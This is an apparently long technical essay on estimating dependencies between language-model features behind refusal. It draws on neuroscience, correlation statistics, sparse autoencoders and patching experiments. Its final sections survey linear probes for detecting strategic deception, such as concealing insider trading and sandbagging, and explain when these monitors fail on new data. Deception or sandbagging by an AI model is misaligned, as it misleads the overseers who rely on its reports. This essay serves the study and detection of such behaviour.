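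Some apparent flips are judge errors. Of 81 flips by Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, Larsen attributes at least 9 to judge noise alone. If a judge mislabels 2% of replies, 87% of prompts that the model always refuses would appear mixed after 100 rollouts. The centered estimator gives these prompts little weight, but they could still dominate the estimate if there were many of them. Requiring each outcome to make up at least 10% of a prompt's rollouts would exclude nearly all of them.

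Even with a perfect judge, the sample would consist of borderline requests, where a small difference in wording can change the outcome. The same difference might have no effect on a request that the model firmly refuses. Centering also removes any cause that is constant within a prompt. Suppose the model refuses one request more often than another because a harmfulness feature equals 5 in every rollout of the first and 1 in every rollout of the second. The centered estimate for that feature is exactly zero.

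## Estimating dependencies between features

A direction that separates refusals from answers doesn't show how the model gets from a request to a refusal. A weapons feature might raise a harmfulness feature, which then raises a refusal feature, or it might act on the refusal feature directly. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how the features depend on one another, and a contrast between two conditions provides almost no information about those dependencies.

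### Why two conditions are not enough

With two equally common conditions, the between-condition covariance matrix is δδᵀ/4. This matrix has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the same vector, so any two features that both differ between conditions have a signal correlation of +1 or −1. If 100 features differ between harmful and harmless prompts, all 4,950 of their pairwise correlations are +1 or −1, regardless of how the features are connected. The signs show which features rise and which fall, but δ already shows this.

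Tang, Zylberberg and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with recordings from mouse visual cortex in *Stimulus type shapes the topology of cellular functional networks*. They calculated signal correlations for gratings, photographs and movies but not for full-screen flashes, which had only two conditions, dark and light.

More conditions help, but each one raises the maximum rank of the between-condition covariance by at most one. With k conditions there are k average activations, and their deviations from the overall average sum to zero when weighted by how common each condition is. The deviations therefore span at most k − 1 dimensions, which limits the rank to k − 1. Ten categories of harmful request and one harmless class give a rank of at most 10. For 100 features, the covariance can have an inverse only with at least 101 conditions.

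To see what a single contrast misses, let c be 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and let e₁ and e₂ be independent sources of variation with variance 1. Three different mechanisms give the same δ:

| Mechanism | Harmfulness H | Refusal R | δ | Correlation within a class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness drives refusal | 2c + e₁ | H + e₂ | (2, 2) | 0.71 |
| Refusal drives harmfulness | R + e₁ | 2c + e₂ | (2, 2) | 0.71 |
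| The class drives both | 2c + e₁ | 2c + e₂ | (2, 2) | 0 |

The within-class correlation distinguishes the last mechanism from the other two, but it has no direction, so it can't distinguish the first from the second. Direction is easier to determine in language models than in brains because later layers cannot affect earlier ones while a model processes a fixed text. If H and R are in different layers, their order rules out one direction.

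### Pooling the two classes

Researchers often correlate features across all prompts without separating the classes. Suppose the classes are equally common, δ = (2, 2), and within each class both features have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.5. Every entry of the between-condition covariance matrix is 1, so the pooled variances are 2 and the pooled covariance is 0.5.

| Source of variation | Covariance | Correlation |
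| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a class | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Between classes | 1 | +1 |
| Pooled | 0.5 | +0.25 |

As with neurons A and B, pooling reverses the sign of the correlation.

The pooled correlation also depends on how many prompts of each class the researcher collected. If a fraction p of the prompts is harmful, the between-condition covariance is p(1 − p)δδᵀ. With 10% harmful prompts, each of its entries falls to 0.36 and the pooled correlation becomes −0.14/1.36, or about −0.10. The edge in a feature graph therefore changes sign even though the model is the same. Subtracting each class's average before computing the correlation avoids this problem.

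### Partial correlation

Even within one class, two features can be correlated because of a third. Suppose a weapons feature W drives harmfulness H, and H drives refusal R:

W = e₀, H = W + e₁, R = H + e₂

where the e's are independent with variance 1. The correlation between W and R is 0.58, although W affects R only through H.

The partial correlation between two variables is what remains after removing the part that the other variables predict. As *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) explains, we regress each of the two on all the others and correlate the residuals. We can also read it from the inverse covariance matrix Ω = Σ⁻¹:

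partial correlation of i and j = −Ωᵢⱼ / √(Ωᵢᵢ Ωⱼⱼ)

In the example,

| Ω | W | H | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| H | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| R | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The partial correlation is 0.5 between W and H, 0.71 between H and R, and 0 between W and R, which recovers the chain. For Gaussian variables, a zero in Ω means two variables are independent once we know all the others.

Controlling for more variables can make independent features look dependent. Suppose a violence feature and a fraud feature are independent, and R is their sum plus noise, where the two features and the noise each have variance 1. Controlling for R gives its two causes a partial correlation of −0.5, because if R is high and violence is absent, fraud is a likely explanation. A researcher can avoid this problem by predicting each feature only from features in earlier layers.

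### What breaks partial correlations

An unmeasured common cause is the most familiar problem, and the class of the prompt can be one. For example, three features may be independent within each class and have δ = (2, 2, 2). If the researcher pools two equally common classes, every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and a partial correlation of 1/3, so the graph shows an edge between every pair when there should be none. Neuroscientists face the same problem with neurons they don't record. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examines models that jointly estimate how neurons respond to a stimulus and to each other. Unobserved activity that is correlated over time distorts these estimates, and the errors are worse when neurons are more strongly coupled.

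When relationships are nonlinear, linear methods can miss an edge or add a false one. For example, if A and B are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and R = A × B, then A and B completely determine R, yet all three pairwise correlations are zero. If instead W affects R only through a curved function of H, a linear regression on H removes just part of that effect, and the rest may look like a direct link from W to R.

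Sparse activations cause a different problem. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero on any given token, and none are negative, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that Gaussian methods then give inconsistent estimates, meaning that they can converge to the wrong graph however much data there is. It recommends recording only whether each feature is on or off and fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

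P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the state of feature i, hᵢ controls how often it is on, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is analogous to an entry in Ω. A coupling of zero means two features are independent given the other features.

The paper tested this on artificial activations made by adding points from four of 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The couplings grouped features by shape most cleanly when the autoencoder had roughly 8 to 16 active features per input. The theorem behind the method requires every on-off pattern of features to have some chance of occurring. These autoencoders kept a fixed number of features active, which rules out most patterns, so the good result doesn't follow from the theorem.

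The last difficulty is that all of a model's features are fixed functions of the same text, with no independent noise. If a "bomb" feature and an "explosives" feature have the same value on every prompt in the sample, a researcher can't tell from those activations which of the two refusal depends on. The covariance matrix has no inverse, and a regression can divide the weight between the two features in any way. Sampling repeated rollouts of one prompt doesn't solve this, because the features at later positions are all computed from the same sampled tokens. The researcher has to either find texts on which the two features differ or change one of them directly.

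### Correlated activity and measured synapses

Neuroscientists call a network of statistical links between neurons "functional connectivity", to distinguish it from the physical wiring. Noise correlations are one way to estimate it. *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* notes that a positive noise correlation can come from shared input as well as from a direct connection. But if an experimenter stimulates one neuron and another responds, there must be some path from the first to the second.

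Tang and colleagues looked instead for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire, or stay silent, shortly after the other fired. They used recordings of hundreds of neurons in six visual areas and built a separate network for each type of stimulus. They did not separate signal correlations from noise correlations. Natural images and movies produced fewer links than gratings did. Three-neuron patterns of links were about equally common under all the stimuli, but different neurons took part in them. The physical wiring is nearly fixed during the experiment, so a change of stimulus must be able to add or remove a functional link without changing any synapse.

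In *Functional specificity of local synaptic connections in neocortical networks* (2011), Ko, Hofer and colleagues compared correlations with actual synapses. They imaged neurons in the visual cortex of anesthetized mice shown gratings and movies. They then cut slices of the same tissue, found the same cells, made one cell fire at a time and checked whether its neighbors responded. They found 43 of 222 possible connections.

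The chance of a connection between neurons rose from 11% (5 of 44) when their signal correlation over the frames of a movie was below 0.05 to 50% (13 of 26) when it was above 0.15. Connections also became more common as noise correlation increased, but this evidence is much weaker because only 12 pairs had suitable simultaneous recordings. Ko and colleagues suggest that neurons with similar responses share input from elsewhere, which could have helped them form connections during development.

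Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, extended the result on signal correlation across layers and areas. They had activity recordings and an electron-microscope reconstruction of about a cubic millimeter of one mouse's visual cortex. They compared the synaptic partners of 148 neurons with neurons whose branches came within 5 micrometers of the same axons without forming a synapse. The partners' responses were more similar to those of the 148 neurons, so proximity alone doesn't explain the wiring. To estimate signal correlations, they used a neural network that predicts each neuron's response to new videos, and ran it on 250 ten-second clips.

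These two studies are consistent with the rank argument, even though signal correlation helped predict connections. The correlations came from many movie frames, which provide far more than two conditions. The experimenters also learned what a signal correlation implies about connections by measuring synapses. A language model may have no comparable rule that similar features connect, and researchers would have to establish any such rule by measuring connections.

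The evidence on noise correlation is less consistent. In mouse visual cortex, Montijn and colleagues found that noise correlation between cells depended on the distance between them, but similarity of preferred direction did not. They propose that noise correlations come from broad bursts of input through many weak synapses, while tuning depends on stronger or more reliable ones. If they are right, noise correlation is a poor guide to the connections that most affect a neuron's response.

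Even with large amounts of data from every neuron, sophisticated methods can fail to recover a network's true wiring. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* (2019, published in 2020), Das and Fiete showed that such methods tended to infer connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected. The error arises when the statistical model doesn't match the network's real dynamics, which is practically always the case.

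The chain from W to H to R shows how such an error can persist even with unlimited data. Suppose the researcher measures H with independent noise of variance 1. Controlling for the measured value removes only part of the association through H, so the partial correlation between W and R is 0.32 instead of 0. More data will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to zero. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their features can easily cause the same error.

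To reduce the bias, Das and Fiete suggest adding strong noise to the network or pushing it far from its usual state. *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), a note from Fiete's laboratory, says a simple suppressive input may be enough. Their networks are recurrent, whereas a transformer processing a fixed text has no loops, so the size of the bias may differ greatly. But bias could still arise in a transformer, because features in neighboring layers are often strongly correlated and a linear model of a transformer is certainly misspecified.

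### Feature co-activation graphs

The simplest way to make a graph of a language model's features is to connect the ones that are active together. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) borrows the term "functional connectivity" for correlations between a model's neurons across the tokens of a text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts how often two features are present in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter of a textbook. The meaning of an edge depends on the unit. Two features might be present in the same chapter because the book covers their topics together, but never in the same sentence.

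Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built a graph of Gemma 2 2B's features for each prompt. A typical prompt gave three countries' capitals and asked for a fourth. They took the most active features at each token and connected two features in adjacent layers if their correlation across the prompt's tokens exceeded 0.9. They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and looked for groups that remained connected.

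They tested the groups by switching one off and amplifying another. For example, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group made the model answer "English" to a question about China's language.

| Share of successful replacements | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept (such as the country) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as "capital of") | 93% | 98% | 23% |
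| Both together | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The groups clearly influence the answers, at least in the first two tasks. But the test doesn't show that the edges inside a group are real. If two features are each active only on the same single token of a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1. They could both be responding to the word "China" without either affecting the other. A layer also passes on most of what it receives, so nearly the same feature can appear in several layers and look like a chain.

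Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use a regression that removes some of these indirect links. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the features at one location from those at an earlier one:

minimize ‖Z_later − AᵀZ_earlier‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The second term penalizes the total size of the coefficients in A, which sets most of them to zero. The rest become edges. Since the predictors all come earlier in the computation, the method doesn't condition on common effects.

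The most useful test of CircuitLasso used small transformers whose true circuits are known. Yin and colleagues counted the edges each method got wrong on 17 tasks. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 and 3.61 for two methods that estimate the effects of interventions. It ran about three times as fast as the more accurate of those two. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. So a method that uses only activations can sometimes recover a circuit about as well as methods that approximate interventions. But these networks were small and partly artificial, and a researcher can measure their relevant components directly.

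Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a collection about grammar. One edge connected a "hunger/thirst" feature to a feature for words ending in "-self". They consider this edge spurious and suspect that the two often occur in the same sentence. They describe another edge, from eating to hunger, as backward, but the order of a computation need not follow the order of events in the world. A model could reasonably infer hunger from a mention of eating.

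Yin and colleagues also deleted features and edges and found that a small subset accounted for most of the model's behavior on the task. This supports the graph as a whole but doesn't verify each edge. They warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects, and they interpret the regression's residuals as errors of the linear approximation rather than noise.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) combines correlations with interventions on individual units. The researchers recorded twelve units while a model repeatedly reconstructed its own response. They correlated each unit with the others one step later, and held single units at altered values to see which others changed. They gave both kinds of data to a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for a graph consistent with all the data.

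### Circuits from contrastive pairs

Studies of refusal more often start from pairs of prompts. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one activation with its value from another prompt, and measures how the output changes. Doing this separately for tens of thousands of features takes too long, so many studies use attribution patching, an approximation based on the gradient:

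effect of feature i ≈ (∂m/∂aᵢ) × (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)

where m is a measure of refusal, aᵢ is the feature's value and aᵢ′ is its replacement. A feature with the same value in both prompts gets a score of exactly zero, however strongly the output depends on it.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) pairs one harmless base prompt, such as a request for three adjectives describing a day, with harmful variants from several categories, which keeps the sentence structure roughly constant. It scores the model's components by their gradients, using stock phrases of refusal and compliance as the two outcomes. These scores predict the effects of intervening on the components but do not measure them directly.

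Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a dependency between two sets of features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They considered only features close to the difference-of-means refusal direction and used attribution patching to find which of these were important for refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. They called features that appeared in every category refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories harm features.

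They then multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured how much the refusal features weakened at the end of the prompt. As a control, they did the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Reduction in refusal features | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After changing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| After changing random features | 5% | 19% |

This is direct evidence that the first set influences the second, which no correlation could provide, but it doesn't show which harm feature affects which refusal feature. The control is also weaker than its size suggests, because most features are zero on any given prompt and multiplying zero by −3 changes nothing. The harm features, however, took negative values that a sparse autoencoder never produces, so part of the effect may not occur in ordinary use.

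Other studies test whole sets of features. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) scaled a set of safety features up and down on harmful prompts that it had not used to find them. Suppressing the set greatly reduced refusals, while random sets of the same size had no systematic effect. The experiment shows that the set affects refusal, but not how its features are connected.

Intervening on two groups separately and then together can help show whether they contribute separately or one acts through the other. Suppose switching off either group lowers a refusal score by 10. If the groups contribute separately, switching off both should lower it by about 20. If the first group acts only through the second, switching off both should still lower it by 10. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) applied this test to two groups of neurons in Qwen3-4B, one that promotes refusal and one that suppresses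 compliance. The joint effect was within 12.6% of the sum of the separate effects, which is good evidence against one group acting only through the other.

### Features upstream of the refusal direction

A researcher can also work backward from the refusal direction, as Lee, Breck and Arditi did for Gemma 2 2B in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025). They took the difference-of-means direction at layer 15 and projected the activation at the last prompt token onto it. They then calculated the gradient of this projection with respect to the activations at layer 5, and looked for sparse autoencoder features whose directions matched the gradient.

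They used three handwritten prompts that the model answers but that lie close to its refusal boundary. One was a request for a strategy for hugging a person. The best-matching features included sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The features that pointed most strongly away from refusal included social gestures, farewells and greetings.

Lee and colleagues tested the features by adding them to the activations on the prompt. The model then refused, usually giving a reason related to the feature. For example, when they added a feature for scams to a question about getting paid by a client, the model refused to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal measure. A reader of the post cautioned that a model may decide to refuse first and invent the reason afterward, so the gradient and the refusal itself are better evidence than the stated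 reason.

The gradient shows what would change the refusal measure, which can differ from what produced its current value. Suppose feature A has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 5, while feature B has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1. Adding one unit of A would raise the measure by 5, but A contributes nothing to its current value, whereas B contributes about 4. The model had answered the question about hugging, so the sexual content feature is something that could have made it refuse. Lee and colleagues expect the method to work less well on prompts that the model already refuses, because the refusal measure may no longer respond to small changes. They also chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

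This design uses the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts only to define the target, which is the refusal direction. It estimates the edges from how the model computes that target on a single prompt, so topic differences between the two classes cannot create an edge by themselves. Those differences can still distort the target, because the refusal direction includes everything that differed between the classes.

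### Matched, random and average replacements

Every patching experiment needs a replacement value, and the choice of value affects which edges appear. Suppose the model refuses only requests that are harmful and ask for instructions, and its refusal score is H × Q, where H tracks harm and Q tracks asking for instructions. On the original prompt, H is 4 and Q is 3, so the score is 12.

| Source of the replacement | H, Q in that source | Drop from replacing H | Drop from replacing Q |
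| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched harmless request | 0, 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Unrelated statement | 0, 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Average over many texts | 1, 1 | 9 | 8 |

With the matched request, there is no edge from Q to refusal because both prompts ask for instructions. Leaving out this edge is correct for explaining why the model refuses only one of the prompts, but wrong for explaining what refusal depends on. If both prompts concerned the same harmful subject and only one asked for instructions, there would be an edge from Q to refusal but none from H.

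Replacements from random prompts reveal more of these shared requirements, but they change many things at once. Replacing a whole activation with one from an unrelated text may stop a refusal only because the model no longer represents a request. Replacing single features is more selective, but it can create combinations that no text produces, such as a high value for "bomb" with no weapons features active. Results also vary with the random prompt, so a researcher should use many prompts and check how much the results differ.

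An average gives one stable replacement, but it may not resemble any real activation. If H is 0 on half of the texts and 4 on the other half, its average is 2, which never occurs. The average also depends on the mixture of texts. If most of the sample is harmful prompts, H's average is high, and replacing H with it will barely affect refusal.

Finally, replacing a feature measures its total effect, including its effects through later features. In the chain from W to H to R, raising W by 1 raises R by 1, which could look like a direct edge. To test for a direct edge, the researcher has to change W while holding H at its original value. In this chain, R then stays the same. This test is the experimental counterpart of partial correlation, and it too can give the wrong answer if the researcher has not measured everything between the two features.

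## How broad the data should be

Averages and covariances both depend on which texts a researcher collects. A hundred requests about fraud, a million ordinary conversations and a crawl of the web would each give a different estimate. Researchers can choose how broad the texts are whether they use contrast or covariation. For example, they can contrast harmful and harmless requests that span many topics and formats, or compute a covariance from only a hundred fraud requests.

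Narrow data contain many examples of the behavior, but the correlations found in them may not hold elsewhere. General text covers far more situations but may contain too few refusals to affect the estimate much.

### Learning features without labels

A sparse autoencoder's training data have no condition labels. If x̂ is its reconstruction of an activation x, training minimizes the average over all tokens of

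‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly feature i is active. The second term keeps most features at zero. (Some versions cap the number of active features instead.)

The autoencoder therefore learns from the total variation in activations, both within and between conditions. The between-condition part is again p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is now the share of tokens in one condition. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 in a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts. It is about 0.00001 if only one token in 100,000 comes at the end of a harmful request, so the same δ contributes about 1/25,000 as much variance.

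An autoencoder may give a rare behavior no feature of its own, because leaving out a feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens with strength a adds only roughly pa² to the average error. Suppose a refusal feature has strength 10 on one token in 100,000, and a punctuation feature has strength 1 on one token in 100. Leaving out the refusal feature adds 0.001 to the error, and leaving out the punctuation feature adds 0.01, so an autoencoder with room for only one would keep the punctuation feature. In chat data where the refusal feature is active on one token in 1,000, leaving it out would add 0.1, so the autoencoder would keep the refusal feature instead.

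Sparsity gives the autoencoder information that a covariance matrix lacks. If two independent features have the same variance, variance is equal in every direction of the plane they span, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish the features' own directions from a 45° rotation of them. A sparse autoencoder can, because most activations need only one of the original directions but both of the rotated ones.

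### Web text, chat data and the refusal direction

In 2024, researchers tested how much an autoencoder's training text matters for refusal, using a very small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two autoencoders on the model's middle layer, each with 32,768 features, using 400 million tokens for each. One used the Pile, a general text collection, and the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chatbot conversations.

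The two dictionaries looked similar by the usual measure. On chat data, the chat-trained one explained 81% of the variance in activations and the general one explained 75%. The gap was much larger for the refusal direction, which the researchers estimated as a difference of means and then approximated with a few features from each dictionary. It took more than 32 features from the general dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat-trained one did.

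The feature closest to the refusal direction in each dictionary suggests why. In the chat-trained dictionary, that feature was active mostly on template tokens after a harmful request. In the general dictionary, it was active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. General text often mentions harm but rarely contains a request for help with it.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on the base model (the model before chat training). Autoencoders trained on base-model activations from chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than those trained on chat-model activations from general text. So the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, although the researchers tested only one model and trained one autoencoder per combination.

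### Features before and after chat training

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the base models with general text, then applied them to the chat models' activations on conversations. Switching from general text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. In their view, chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

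They tested this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. From one base-model dictionary, they selected the 64 features that rose most on harmful prompts, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. Only 5 features were in both sets. They then combined the features in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| | Selected on chat model | Selected on base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
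| Cosine with refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safety score after removing the approximation | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |

The safety score, the share of responses to harmful prompts that were safe, was 1.0 before the intervention. Removing the approximation built from chat-selected features lowered it as much as removing the refusal direction itself.

A dictionary trained on the base model can therefore contain directions that affect refusal in the chat model. The evidence that chat training adds no new features is much weaker. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (64 random directions would account for less than 3%). The rest may be spread over many other features or missing from the dictionary. The base model also has no chat template, so Galichin and colleagues measured its activations at a newline instead, which could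 explain some of the low overlap.

### Wider and more specialized dictionaries

Learning more features is one way to capture rare concepts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million features. It was trained on the GPT-4o base model with pretraining text, then applied to conversations with chat-trained versions. But size alone may not be enough. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features.

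Another approach is to continue training a general autoencoder on text about one subject. For physics, researchers began with a sample of 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a web collection. At the same sparsity, the specialized autoencoder preserved the language model's predictions on physics text better than one trained further on the whole collection.

The specialized autoencoder could also overfit to the format of the sample. Retrieving text by shared words gave poor results on physics questions written as instructions, while retrieving it by meaning worked better. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on the instruction-style questions. A dictionary specialized for refusal could easily overfit to one collection of harmful prompts in the same way.

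Even within a specialized dataset, the average loss favors common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss,

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. It approaches the average loss as t goes to zero and the largest loss as t grows. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2 and the tilted loss at t = 1 is 3.7. Training with it puts more weight on badly reconstructed examples, which often contain rare concepts. The cost is that its features allow less precise control over individual concepts.

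*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) specializes by keeping the general autoencoder fixed and training a second one on its errors in the new domain, so the old features can't degrade. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on clinical text and found less linear structure in their errors than in those of Gemma Scope, Google's general set, which suggests that the clinical autoencoders missed fewer linear features. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, reduced reconstruction error on chat models by changing how the training text is arranged. They replaced the usual blocks, which join unrelated texts, with a sequential method suited to chat data.

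### Similar reconstruction, different features

A researcher can also collect more text of the same kind. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with one in the reference and counted a match only if two cosines were at least 0.7, one for the weights that detect the feature and one for the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B with two designs, one that penalizes feature strengths and one that limits how many features are active:

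| Training tokens | Matched, penalty | Matched, limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference, but most features did not match, so two researchers could build different feature graphs for refusal from dictionaries that look equally good. Less data may not be the only reason for the mismatch, since autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn different features.

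Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features from two training runs will agree in the limit of unlimited data if four conditions hold: both runs have the same objective over the same distribution of activations, their average losses converge to that objective, training finds the optimum, and the optimum is unique apart from the order of the features. A random subsample can satisfy the first condition. Chat data and web text do not, because their distributions differ, so dictionaries trained on them may still disagree however much text each one gets.

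Selecting the most varied activations also changes the distribution. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were far apart, another model could describe the resulting features more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. For Gemma, the selected activations were 19% to 29% longer on average than those in the full set.

### Searching for a feature on one dataset

Even when a dictionary is trained on broad data, the labeled examples used to search it may be narrow. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for Gemma 2 features that track whether a question is answerable. They searched with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, then tested the features on other kinds of questions.

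On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Results on other datasets were very uneven. Some features matched the probe on another set of passage questions but did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity. At an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD did not select them. Combining more of the selected features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other datasets.

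Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had similar trouble when they tried to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B. Further training on chat data improved their autoencoders but closed only about half of the gap to a linear probe. Probes on about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training set, but on new jailbreaks and datasets they did worse than the linear probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.999.

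The features did reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples, which came from Alpaca, contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's excellent transfer depended partly on this cleaning. Their training set also included several jailbreaks and harmless tasks that quoted harmful text, such as counting the words in a request. Google DeepMind (2025) has continued to develop these tools with Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of Gemma 3 and includes some tools designed for the chat versions.

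### Probes on new data

A probe's weights are roughly Σ⁻¹δ, with both quantities estimated on the training set. On new data, its separability is

J_new(w) = (w·δ_new)² / (wᵀΣ_new w)

and the ranking is correct only if w·δ_new is positive. A change in covariance alone can hurt, as the earlier two-feature example showed, but a change in δ can reverse the ranking.

In that example, with a correlation of 0.9, the best readout was (1.1, −0.8). Suppose harmful requests in a new dataset average 0.5 higher on the first feature and 2 higher on the second, instead of 2 and 1, while the covariance stays the same. w·δ_new is 0.55 − 1.6 = −1.05, and the AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.075. Both features are still higher on harmful requests, but the probe now usually ranks harmful requests below harmless ones. Weights of (2, 1), the old δ, would have given an AUROC of 0.77 on the new dataset.

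Deception probes have sometimes transferred very well to new data and sometimes ranked responses in reverse. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on simple data, including roleplay scenarios, and tested them on more realistic behavior by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999. The threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, which are broader than the data used to find the probe's direction. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

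A small replication in 2026 used five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Its probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.47 across 30 tests on other datasets. When trained on roleplay, the probes ranked sandbagging responses backward in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27. These results do not contradict the earlier one, because the small models processed text that the 70B model had written and the probe's design was somewhat different.

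A follow-up to that replication tested whether the reversal depended on which tokens the probe averaged. It replaced each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that stated the same answer, using 912 examples and a single 3B model:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole response | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Last four tokens | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Substituting the fixed sentence helped one probe and hurt the other. Averaging over the whole response mixes the model's reasoning, answer and formatting, so δ and Σ describe a different quantity than they would if computed from activations at the last few tokens. The substitution also removed the reasoning that showed a response was deceptive, so we can't tell from the experiment whether formatting caused the original reversal.

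### Selecting principal components

When a probe fails on new data, the information it needs may still be available. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for 231 of its roleplay responses. They computed principal components from the total covariance of these activations, with both classes pooled, and kept the top 100.

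They then searched for a small subset of components that would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved a roleplay-trained probe's AUROC on the new dataset, using labels from part of that dataset and testing on the rest. The search stopped at 8 to 15 components. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder datasets:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
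| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on roleplay, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplay, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplay, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The right subset therefore almost closed the gap, but finding it required labeled examples of the new kind of deception. Yoo and Skapars treat this result as an upper bound on transfer. Selecting the same number of components by highest variance instead gave much worse results on both datasets.

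Fisher's discriminant shows roughly why the choice matters. Let component i have variance λᵢ, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the differences between the classes on that component in the training data and the new data. The components are uncorrelated in the training data, so the probe gives component i a weight proportional to aᵢ/λᵢ. The average scores in the new data then differ by

Σ aᵢ bᵢ / λᵢ

A component helps the probe if its difference between conditions has the same sign in training and in the new data, and hurts if the signs are opposite. Suppose two components each have variance 1, with differences of (1, 1) in training and (1, −2) in the new data. The products of these differences sum to −1, so the probe ranks the new data backward. Keeping only the first component gives +1.

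The second component separates the new classes better but makes a roleplay-trained probe worse. This may explain why they got an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging when they trained a probe on roleplay using only the components that a sandbagging-trained probe relied on most.

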